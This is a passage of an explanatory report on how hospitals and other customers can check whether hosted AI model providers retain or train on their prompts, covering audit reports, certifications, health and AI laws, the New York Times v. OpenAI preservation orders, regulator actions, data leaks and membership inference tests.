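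The criteria are general, so much depends on how the provider words its controls. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is one of the few organisations to have made its report public. Under the criterion on disposal, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) lists controls that require "formal retention and disposal procedures", the destruction of old storage media, and the removal of customers' confidential data when they leave the service. As with NIST's SI-12, none of these controls sets a retention period, so a model provider with the same controls could keep a discharge note for years under its own procedures. A Type 1 report also covers only the design of the procedures, so METR's auditor had no reason to test whether anyone follows them.

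A Type 2 report shows more. The software company Uplevel (2023) posted its report for the year to November 2022 on its website. The auditor questioned staff, watched them work, inspected documents and system logs, and repeated some procedures independently. To test whether the company ran background checks, the auditor picked five new employees and found that one had started work without a completed check. The auditor then picked five more, found no further problem, and recorded the exception.

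Uplevel disciplined nobody and took on no contractors that year, so the auditor judged only the design of its controls for those events. The auditor explained this in the result column but also entered the standard phrase "No deviations noted". A control that deletes data when a customer leaves could get the same result if no customer left during the year, and a hospital skimming the report for exceptions would take it as a pass.

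The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the provider meets its commitments "in all material respects". A patient would care if their note appeared in a crash dump, but an auditor of a company with millions of users would probably not consider that one note material.

### Subcontractors outside the audit

Model providers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and a SOC 2 report can treat these subcontractors in two ways. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, under the inclusive method the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls, and the subcontractor's managers sign their own statement about them. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out. Carve-outs are far more common, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, partly because the provider can finish its audit without the subcontractor's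 cooperation.

METR's audit report carves out Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts METR's systems, so the auditor assumed that AWS destroys old disks properly but did not check. METR's software list also includes OpenAI and Datadog, which collects its system logs, but the report names only AWS as a subcontractor whose controls METR depends on. A hospital reading a model provider's report should compare the provider's software list with its carved-out subcontractors, because a logging company can hold prompts and appear only on the software list.

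AICPA guidance quoted by the audit firm Linford & Company requires a provider to monitor its subcontractors' controls, whether the provider's audit includes those controls or carves them out. In practice this often means reading the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report once a year, as METR does with AWS's. AWS's latest reports, announced in *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*, cover 185 services over the year to September 2025. AWS gives the detailed SOC 2 report to customers and publishes only a shorter SOC 3 report.

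Suppose a hospital buys its summarising software from a small firm that calls OpenAI's API. A patient note then passes through the firm, OpenAI and OpenAI's cloud companies. Each company may have a clean SOC 2 report, but the reports may cover different periods and have different exclusions. Someone at the hospital has to compare them to find the machines that none of them covers.

### Could an audit test deletion or training?

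A SOC 2 report could contain both tests. The confidentiality criteria require a company to dispose of confidential information as promised. The privacy criteria cover how long the company keeps personal information and limit what it can use that information for, which gives an auditor a reason to examine training. A report limited to security, like METR's, leaves much less room for either test. The privacy criteria protect only personal information, so protection for a law firm's merger plans or a company's source code would depend on the confidentiality criteria and the provider's own controls.

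OpenAI's latest report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Trust Portal*. That scope gave the auditor grounds to examine both promises. Only authenticated users can access the report to see whether the auditor searched the logs for a set of ZDR requests. The report does not cover features launched after June.

DeepL, a German company that runs hosted translation models, makes the most direct public claim. It says its SOC 2 Type 2 audit verified that it never stores the text that customers translate with its Pro service. This shows that a provider can include non-retention in the scope of an audit, but "never" is stronger than the reasonable assurance that auditors give. DeepL supplies the full report only on request, so a customer would have to ask for it to check how the auditor tested the claim. Sending marked sentences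 through the service every month and then searching its storage for them would give an auditor much stronger evidence than reading a configuration file on a single day.

ISO certificates provide less information about testing. The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 27001 for managing information security, ISO 27701 for managing privacy and ISO 42001 for managing AI. A certificate under any of these standards covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and internal reviews a company uses to find and treat its risks. OpenAI holds ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 certificates for its API and business products, and its *Security & privacy* also lists an ISO 42001 management system for its consumer and business products.

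The current ISO 27001 includes a control on deleting information that a company no longer needs. Under the 2019 edition of ISO 27701, which OpenAI's certificate uses, a company that processes personal data for a customer should do so only for the purposes in the customer's documented instructions. It should also delete temporary files, which could include caches and crash dumps, within a documented period. An ISO auditor may well sample evidence on these points, but the certificate doesn't show which evidence the auditor sampled or what it showed. OpenAI's portal lists a statement of applicability, which records the controls a certified company has adopted. A buyer can use it to check that they include deletion.

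### A standard written for model providers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) come closer to the questions a hospital would ask. The Alliance, an industry body, published them in June to accompany its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI services. Under the guidelines, the auditor follows a sample of deletion requests through to completion and checks for data replicated across distributed systems. The auditor also verifies that the provider obtained approval before using customers' content for training, and that it documented any departures from the approved use. Another check is whether the provider's data-flow documents distinguish short-lived from permanent stores and give a retention period for each. Those documents would be a good starting point for tracing the discharge note.

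The guidelines are weakest on prompts. The control on retention and deletion applies to data generally, but its fourteen checks mostly concern training datasets, and an auditor could complete them without opening an abuse monitoring log. A separate check on encryption risks mentions "prompt history retention". To test zero retention, an auditor would have to adapt the training checks to prompts, which the guidelines permit because they allow for professional judgment.

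They also don't bind a provider until it requests an audit that uses them. OpenAI's entry in the Alliance's public registry is at Level 1, which means the company assessed its own controls.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors commonly examine 25 to 60 cases of a control that operates many times a day. If a provider fails to delete a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prompts were all deleted is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When an auditor finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for larger samples.

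| Deletions sampled, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of deletions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Practically none |

A hospital that sends 1,000 notes a day could therefore have around 50 of them kept every day, and a sample of 60 would still show no failures about one time in twenty. At a failure rate of one in a million, the hospital would have about one note kept every three years. Establishing a rate that low would require inspecting three million deletions, which no auditor can do by hand. Very small samples establish little. If the ten employees whose background checks Uplevel's auditor sampled had been drawn at random from a large group, the one failure among them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

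Auditors can reasonably answer this arithmetic by pointing out that software does not skip steps at random as people do. If one program deletes every log after 30 days, an auditor can read its settings, watch it work once and check who can change it. The remaining failures come in clusters, such as a region where nobody installed the program or a week in which it crashed. A random sample can miss a whole cluster, so an auditor should pick cases from every region, product and software version.

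Automated checks, which FedRAMP's 20x also favours, are even better if they cover every record. A program that compares the age of each entry in a log store with the promised retention limit has no sampling error for that store. The auditor then has to examine the program itself, preferably by planting an overdue record to see whether the program detects it.

An automated check covers only the data stores it reads, and a sample represents only the list the auditor drew it from, so neither finds a copy that nobody listed. Auditors call this the problem of completeness. To check that a provider's inventory of models is complete, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor compare it with training job logs and deployment systems. An auditor checking prompt retention could similarly compare the provider's list of data stores with its cloud bills, which include a charge for every disk. This would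 catch many forgotten copies, though a provider that wanted to hide a store could pay for it through an account the auditor never sees.

### When the auditor may not have looked

All this assumes that someone carried out the tests. Delve sells software that helps other companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO audits. In March 2026, DeepDelver's anonymous post *Delve* made allegations against the company, based partly on leaked documents. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, the post accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny.

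Delve disputes the allegations and says its customers' reports are similar because they follow standard industry templates, Inc. reported. Several customers, including the coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to rivals. IANS treated the allegations as unproven. The accounting commentator Oliver had not verified them either but found them specific enough to take seriously (*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*).

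Delve's reply reasonably answers part of the case. Genuine SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard wording, and Uplevel's repeats the same sentences for many controls, so similar text is weak evidence of fraud. Evidence that someone wrote test results before the tests took place would be much stronger, because templates would not explain it.

Whether or not the claims about Delve are true, the usual arrangement leaves room for such abuse. As with most FedRAMP assessments, the provider picks and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the next year if the audit is slow or unpleasant. Accountants' independence rules, licensing and periodic reviews by other firms discourage such abuse, but the hospital seldom sees any of that work. It can check that the audit firm holds a licence and has passed a recent peer review, and it can read the detailed results. The report of a missing background check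 at Uplevel is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the auditor compared real records with the company's policy.

IANS warns that companies that relied on a certification may be liable if it turns out to be flawed. A hospital therefore can't safely rely on a supplier's report without making its own checks.

### Germany, France and Australia

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a catalogue of cloud security criteria called C5. Independent auditors assess providers against the criteria and, as with SOC 2, issue Type 1 or Type 2 reports. DeepL has a Type 2 report. C5 matters especially to hospitals because German law has required a Type 2 report since July 2025 for cloud services that process health data, according to Rödl & Partner (2025), an accounting and law firm.

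C5's criteria are more specific than the AICPA's. The 2020 edition limits how a provider can use metadata, which model providers' contractual promises often don't cover. A provider may use metadata for billing and handling incidents, must anonymise it before using it to improve the service, and must delete it when it is no longer needed for those purposes. A self-harm score attached to a patient's note would arguably fall under these limits, if the auditor accepts OpenAI's view that such scores are metadata. C5 also expects a provider to tell customers when its staff have accessed their unencrypted data without prior consent, though a contract can remove this duty in some cases.

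The BSI released a new edition, C5:2026, this spring. According to Digital Policy Alert, it has 168 criteria, including new ones on separating customers and on confidential computing, which protects data in memory during processing. Stronger separation could help protect data in shared prompt caches. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the new criteria become binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, although providers can adopt them earlier. Until then, a hospital will often receive a report based on the 2020 edition.

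The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities compel companies under their jurisdiction to produce data they control, even when it is stored in Germany. C5 requires a provider to disclose which countries' laws apply to it and to review each official request before handing over data. The BSI went further with the C3A, a non-binding set of criteria on how independently customers can use a cloud service. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026) dates the criteria to 27 April.

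France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants its SecNumCloud qualification only to providers that have a registered office in the European Union and store and process customers' data there. Under version 3.2, shareholders based outside the Union may hold no more than 24% of the company individually and 39% together. An American provider therefore cannot qualify with a service it runs itself. A French hospital could instead use a model that a European company runs on a qualified cloud, but it would have fewer of the most capable models to choose from. These rules reduce the risk of foreign orders to hand over data, but a French court could still demand data that the provider has kept.

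Australia leaves more of the decision to the customer. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and security agency, endorses individual assessors through the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An assessor compares a service with the government's security manual and reports the gaps. The report does not certify the service, and the agency buying the service decides whether to accept the risk.

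| Question | C5, 2020 edition | SecNumCloud 3.2 | IRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The auditor gives an opinion | ANSSI grants or refuses the qualification | The agency, after reading the assessor's report |
| Retention | Deletion when the contract ends; limits on metadata | Secure erasure when the contract ends | The manual sets minimum periods for security logs |
| Training on prompts | Mainly left to the contract | Mainly left to the contract | Mainly left to the contract |
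| Staff access | Provider reports some access to customers | Administration from inside the EU | The assessor examines access controls |
| Foreign legal reach | Disclosure and review of requests | Limits on location and ownership | The agency weighs ownership and location |

### Health data agreements in the United States

In the United States, HIPAA requires hospitals to sign a business associate agreement with almost any company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf. OpenAI offers these agreements, and Anthropic has Enterprise plans that it describes as HIPAA-ready. The government does not certify products as HIPAA-compliant, so a "HIPAA-compliant" badge is a claim by the provider or a private assessor.

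The agreement must state how the provider may use patient information, require safeguards and breach reports, and extend the same restrictions to subcontractors. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the information if feasible. The agreement must also make the provider's books and records available to the federal health department, but HIPAA doesn't give the hospital the same access, so a hospital that wants the right to inspect them has to negotiate for it.

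The agreement limits the provider to permitted uses, which would normally exclude training a general model on identifiable notes. A hospital should check whether the agreement lets the provider use information for its own "proper management and administration", because the provider might argue that this covers improving its misuse classifiers. The hospital should also check whether the provider may remove identifying details from the notes. HIPAA no longer protects properly de-identified data, so the provider could then train on it unless the agreement's training exclusion explicitly covers it.

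### Europe's duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, to record events automatically. The system's provider and the organisation using it will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety laws.

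By contrast, the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The conflict between the two laws is limited because the AI Act requires a record of events but generally not the full text of every prompt. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and these include the input data that led to a match. A triage system could record the time, the software version, the urgency score and a reference number, while the patient's words stay in the hospital's medical record under that record's retention rules.

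The duty also falls on whoever controls the logs. If a software firm builds the triage system on a hosted model, the firm and the hospital can together keep the required record while the model's provider stores nothing. Zero retention at the endpoint is therefore compatible with the AI Act, but the parties have to agree on who keeps what before the system goes live. A model provider could not cite the six-month rule to justify keeping full prompts from every customer, since most uses, including writing a plain-language discharge summary, would probably not count as high-risk.

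Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR also requires a company that processes personal data for a European customer to follow the customer's documented instructions and let the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, inspect its compliance. Providers often offer their SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead of an inspection. A large hospital group could refuse these and send its own auditor to plant marked notes and search for them later, though the provider would still control which systems the auditor could search.

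## Court orders, enforcement and leaks

A court can compel a provider to disclose information that an auditor can only request. It can also force the provider to break its own deletion policy, as a US federal court did with OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. To support the second claim, they sought users' conversations, including ones that users had deleted.

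### The order to keep deleted chats

In American civil cases each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI keep every conversation. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge managing discovery, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. The newspapers renewed their request in May, and on 13 May Wang directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

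OpenAI held tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, too many to read, so both sides expected to study a sample. The newspapers argued that a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats. Wang refused to reconsider the order three days later, noting that OpenAI had not answered this point.

OpenAI (2025) objected in June that nobody had produced evidence of users trying to hide their activity. It argued that, by the newspapers' own estimate, at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. It also complained that the court issued the order a day after the newspapers filed their letter, before OpenAI could reply. OpenAI had described its retention practices to the Times's lawyers in February 2024, and they took ten months to object.

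OpenAI's argument was strongest for the API. The newspapers' theory about selective deletion did not apply to API customers, who could not pick out incriminating logs to delete because the logs expired after 30 days. Wang kept the API under the order anyway. In late June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

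The order did not apply to every customer. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025), writing as OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained which services the order covered.

| Service | OpenAI's usual practice in 2025 | Effect of the May 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting a chat | Kept, including deleted chats |
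| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Removed within 30 days of deletion | Kept, including deleted chats |
| Ordinary API | Removed from logs after 30 days | Kept |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Retention set by the customer's administrators | Not covered |
| API endpoints under ZDR | Prompts and answers not stored | Nothing to keep |

OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and gave only a small legal and security team access, which it audited. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang told the parties the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public.

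The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to continue preserving the outputs of accounts linked to nearly 90 domains that the newspapers had listed, most of them apparently news sites. In an October update to its statement, OpenAI described the data it still held as limited user data from April to September 2025.

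A hospital that sent 1,000 discharge notes a day through the ordinary API could have had about 136,000 notes caught by the order between May and September, plus up to 30,000 already in the logs when it began. This would have been true even if OpenAI had always deleted logs on time. A hospital using ZDR endpoints had no stored notes for the order to cover, even if it used the same model, because OpenAI did not write the text to disk. Not storing the text therefore protected customers better than a policy of deleting it later.

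OpenAI does store Enterprise customers' chats, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that its order excluded them. Another judge could decide to include such chats. For ZDR customers, the evidence that nothing was stored is OpenAI's own statement, although a company that misleads a court about its records takes a serious risk.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It did not include business and API customers, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

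The two sides then disagreed about who would search the 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to look for matching phrases and hand over only relevant conversations. The newspapers wanted all 20 million, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them after removing identifying details. The newspapers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their copying claims. By that estimate, OpenAI's method would have produced roughly 200 to 1,200 conversations.

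In its December appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation private. A chat about someone's finances or immigration status can be sensitive without a name attached. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had protected the Times's own AI chat logs from disclosure. The newspapers argued that the whole sample mattered. Wang agreed, finding that conversations without copied articles were still relevant to OpenAI's defence because they show what people use ChatGPT for. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that OpenAI was misleading its users about the risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*).

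OpenAI's point is sound, but it also applies to the deleted consumer chats the company may keep in de-identified form. If a stranger in a lawyer's office can still learn private things from a de-identified chat, a stranger reading OpenAI's copy could too.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, raised a more basic objection in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. He argued that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected all this data or kept it longer than it needed. The criticism is a little unfair, because users expect to find their old chats, but he does identify why OpenAI had 20 million two-year-old conversations to fight over.

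Stein affirmed the production orders on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but the ruling distinguished that case because users had "voluntarily submitted" their chats to OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The same reasoning would seem to apply to a hospital that sends notes to an API, though the hospital could argue that health privacy law protects the notes.

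OpenAI says on its running page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, that it complied and gave the plaintiffs access under controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, created before the company introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text.

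The parties still dispute what OpenAI kept. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that the plaintiffs complain OpenAI replaced millions of the selected conversations with others, seemingly because it had deleted the originals. If so, deletion protected at least the users whose chats were gone before anyone could collect them.

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of mischaracterising its "reservoirs" of output logs, which they said were already de-identified and searchable. OpenAI had told the court that it kept old conversations compressed in offline storage and that their text could not be searched until it was decompressed. The plaintiffs based part of their motion on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they said contradicted the company's earlier statements. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly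 false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August OpenAI also denied in court that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

The newspapers allege that OpenAI held searchable copies of users' chats in a place its lawyers had not properly described to a federal court. If they are right, an ordinary customer would have had little chance of hearing about it. The allegation is unproven, and the main case was also unresolved at the start of November, when Stein had not yet ruled on whether training on the publishers' articles was fair use. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the filings.

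### What regulators have done about broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, including about privacy. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely by default and used them to improve its speech recognition. When parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it sometimes deleted the audio but kept the written transcripts. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled for $25 million.

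A model provider could make the same mistake by deleting a prompt from its logs but leaving a copy in an error report.

On the same day, the FTC announced a case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. The agency alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

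The FTC had already required other companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar term after the FTC alleged that its diet app had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

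Ordering a provider to destroy a model removes what the model learned from the data, which deleting the original data does not do, but this remedy is much easier to apply to a small face recognition system than to a general language model. If a provider wrongly trained its main model on one hospital's notes, destroying the model would cost the provider hundreds of millions of dollars and interrupt service to customers uninvolved in the dispute. A regulator might settle for retraining at the next opportunity, or for filters that stop the model from repeating the notes. The threat of destruction still gives a provider's lawyers a strong reason to keep customer data away from the training team.

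In January 2024 the FTC's technology staff published a warning to companies that host AI models for other businesses. The staff wrote that these companies have an incentive to collect more data to improve their models, which can conflict with their promises to customers. A company that secretly used customer data could face an order to delete the resulting models. The staff added that promises count whether they appear in a contract, marketing material or an online marketplace, and that leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A likely example is a sales page that advertises zero retention but omits the exceptions.

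The warning created no new rule, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement alone. It could seek a penalty from Amazon because Congress has separately authorised penalties for breaking the rules on children's data. A provider that deceived a law firm might receive only an order to stop, with fines if it later violated the order. The law firm could sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to discover the breach.

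More recent official actions have mostly been inquiries. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and four other companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, including how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether the social network X had lawfully used Europeans' posts to train the Grok models. Those posts were public, so the inquiry has limited bearing on confidential prompts.

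Private lawsuits have addressed the promise about staff access more directly. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI's consumer terms disclose human review by contractors, so the case may depend on whether users could reasonably have understood that disclosure. A provider can win on that question even if the review surprises most of its users.

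### Logs left open to the internet

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken control of the database.

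DeepSeek closed the database within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but that does not establish how long the database had been open, or whether anyone malicious had found it before Wiz did. The immediate failure was the missing password, and logging the full text of people's chats made it worse. Engineers use operational logs to see whether a service is working, and they can usually do that without the full text.

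A company whose app passes users' questions to an AI model can also leak them. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app from the Turkish company Codeway, uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that an independent researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked about suicide. Codeway had misconfigured its storage on Firebase, a Google service for app developers, so outsiders could easily register as authorised users. It fixed the fault within hours of the researcher's report in January. The published account did not establish how long the messages had been exposed.

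This leak could have happened even if all three model providers had kept every promise they made to Codeway. A hospital that buys summarising software from a small firm faces the same risk, and a ZDR agreement between that firm and OpenAI would not reduce the number of notes in the firm's own database.

Bondu, which makes a talking toy for children, ran a web console meant for parents and company staff. The security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could sign in, and that the console did not check whether users were entitled to see the data. The researchers could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and their toys, along with names and birth dates. Bondu took the console down within minutes of hearing from them. It told Wired, which reported the case in January 2026, that it had found no evidence of access by anyone else,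 but that finding depends on the quality of its access records.

Metadata can leak through a subcontractor too. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data about its API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or answers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Even a list of which of a law firm's staff use a particular AI service could help an attacker write a convincing fraudulent email.

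### Failures that stay hidden

These cases show that particular failures happened, and the OpenAI orders show that a promise to delete data has legal limits. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar databases were left open but never reported, or how many prompts passed safely through other systems in the same period.

The cases also over-represent faults that are easy to see from outside. Wiz could find DeepSeek's database because the database had a public address. If a provider's engineers copied customers' prompts to an internal server for debugging, neither an outside scan nor a researcher testing the company's app would find the copies, so someone inside would have to report them. Companies also have more reason to announce a leak that a researcher is about to publish than one that only they know about.

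Lawsuits can uncover more about a company because lawyers can question its employees under oath. The newspapers obtained the testimony behind their July 2026 motion more than two years into their case. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Times had by then spent over $28 million on litigation against AI companies. A hospital that only suspects its provider of keeping notes is unlikely to obtain such testimony, particularly if it has no leaked note to show a judge.

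## Tests that outsiders can run on a hosted model

Even without a subpoena or inspection rights, a hospital can send text to a hosted model and study the responses. If the provider trains on one of the hospital's notes, the next model may give that note a higher probability than it otherwise would. If the provider keeps the note in a cache that customers share, another customer who sends the same text may get a faster response. Researchers have built tests for both effects, and the cache tests have worked much better.

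### Looking for a text in a model's training data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. Membership inference uses this effect to judge whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and flags the text if the average is high. But predictable text can score high even if the model never trained on it. For example, any model trained on medical writing will give a high score to "the patient went home in stable condition". Better versions correct for this by subtracting the score that the same text gets from a reference model that did not train on it.

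Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, except on computer code. One reason is that developers train on enormous datasets and usually go through them about once, so a single text has little effect. Another is that texts outside the training data often repeat parts of it. In Wikipedia articles the developers had held out, about a third of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Discharge notes are full of stock phrases and probably overlap at least as much.

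Some earlier studies reported far better results. Duan and colleagues attribute much of that success to differences in the texts' dates. If the texts outside the training data are all newer than the ones in it, a test can score well just by telling old text from new.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to find out whether a stronger test would work. Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data. Under typical training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for many texts the result could change with the order of the training data. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC of one model to almost 0.8. No hospital could afford 128 reference copies of a frontier model, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what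 a customer should expect.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests for whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched the outside texts to the training texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68. The tests worked better on larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but they worked no better on the 32-billion-parameter model than on the 13-billion-parameter one.

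In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of what one exposure does. They repeated a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The model's developer had already published a run of the same stage without these documents, which served as a nearly perfect reference. When the added document was new and inserted only once, it gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs.

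The effect is real but too uneven to identify single documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

Pooling evidence across documents makes training much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, or 87 when they used an earlier version of the model as the reference. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had also concluded that these tests work on language models only when they combine many documents. A hospital is therefore better off testing whether the provider trained on its notes in general than whether it trained on any particular note.

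### Why a high score is not proof

Before accusing a provider, the hospital also has to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a provider that had not trained on the notes. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that most tests cannot establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would require training new copies of the model without the notes and testing those. The hospital can't do this because it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and training even one copy would cost far too much.

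Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the suspect texts with texts that the model cannot have seen. A hospital could use notes written after the model's training cut-off, but those might mention new drugs or follow a new template, and the model might assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. Notes from just before and just after the cut-off would be more alike. However, the stated cut-off may be wrong, or the provider may have collected its data much earlier, in which case the test would examine notes that could not have been in the training data.

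Outsiders can also test whether a model prefers a published text to its unpublished drafts, but the model may have learned the published wording from other sources. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed every page of the books from its training data. The model would still prefer "Harry Potter" to the other names on the list, because many reviews and fan pages on the web use it. This matters less for hospital notes, which are private, but a case report in a journal or a letter to an insurer can repeat a note's wording.

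The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how large such errors can be. After training, the model assigned higher probability even to scientific papers they had not inserted into its training data, because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was about 1.8 times the additional increase from inserting a paper. Likewise, if a model starts assigning higher probability to a hospital's notes, the reason may be that the provider trained it on medical text lawfully bought from someone else.

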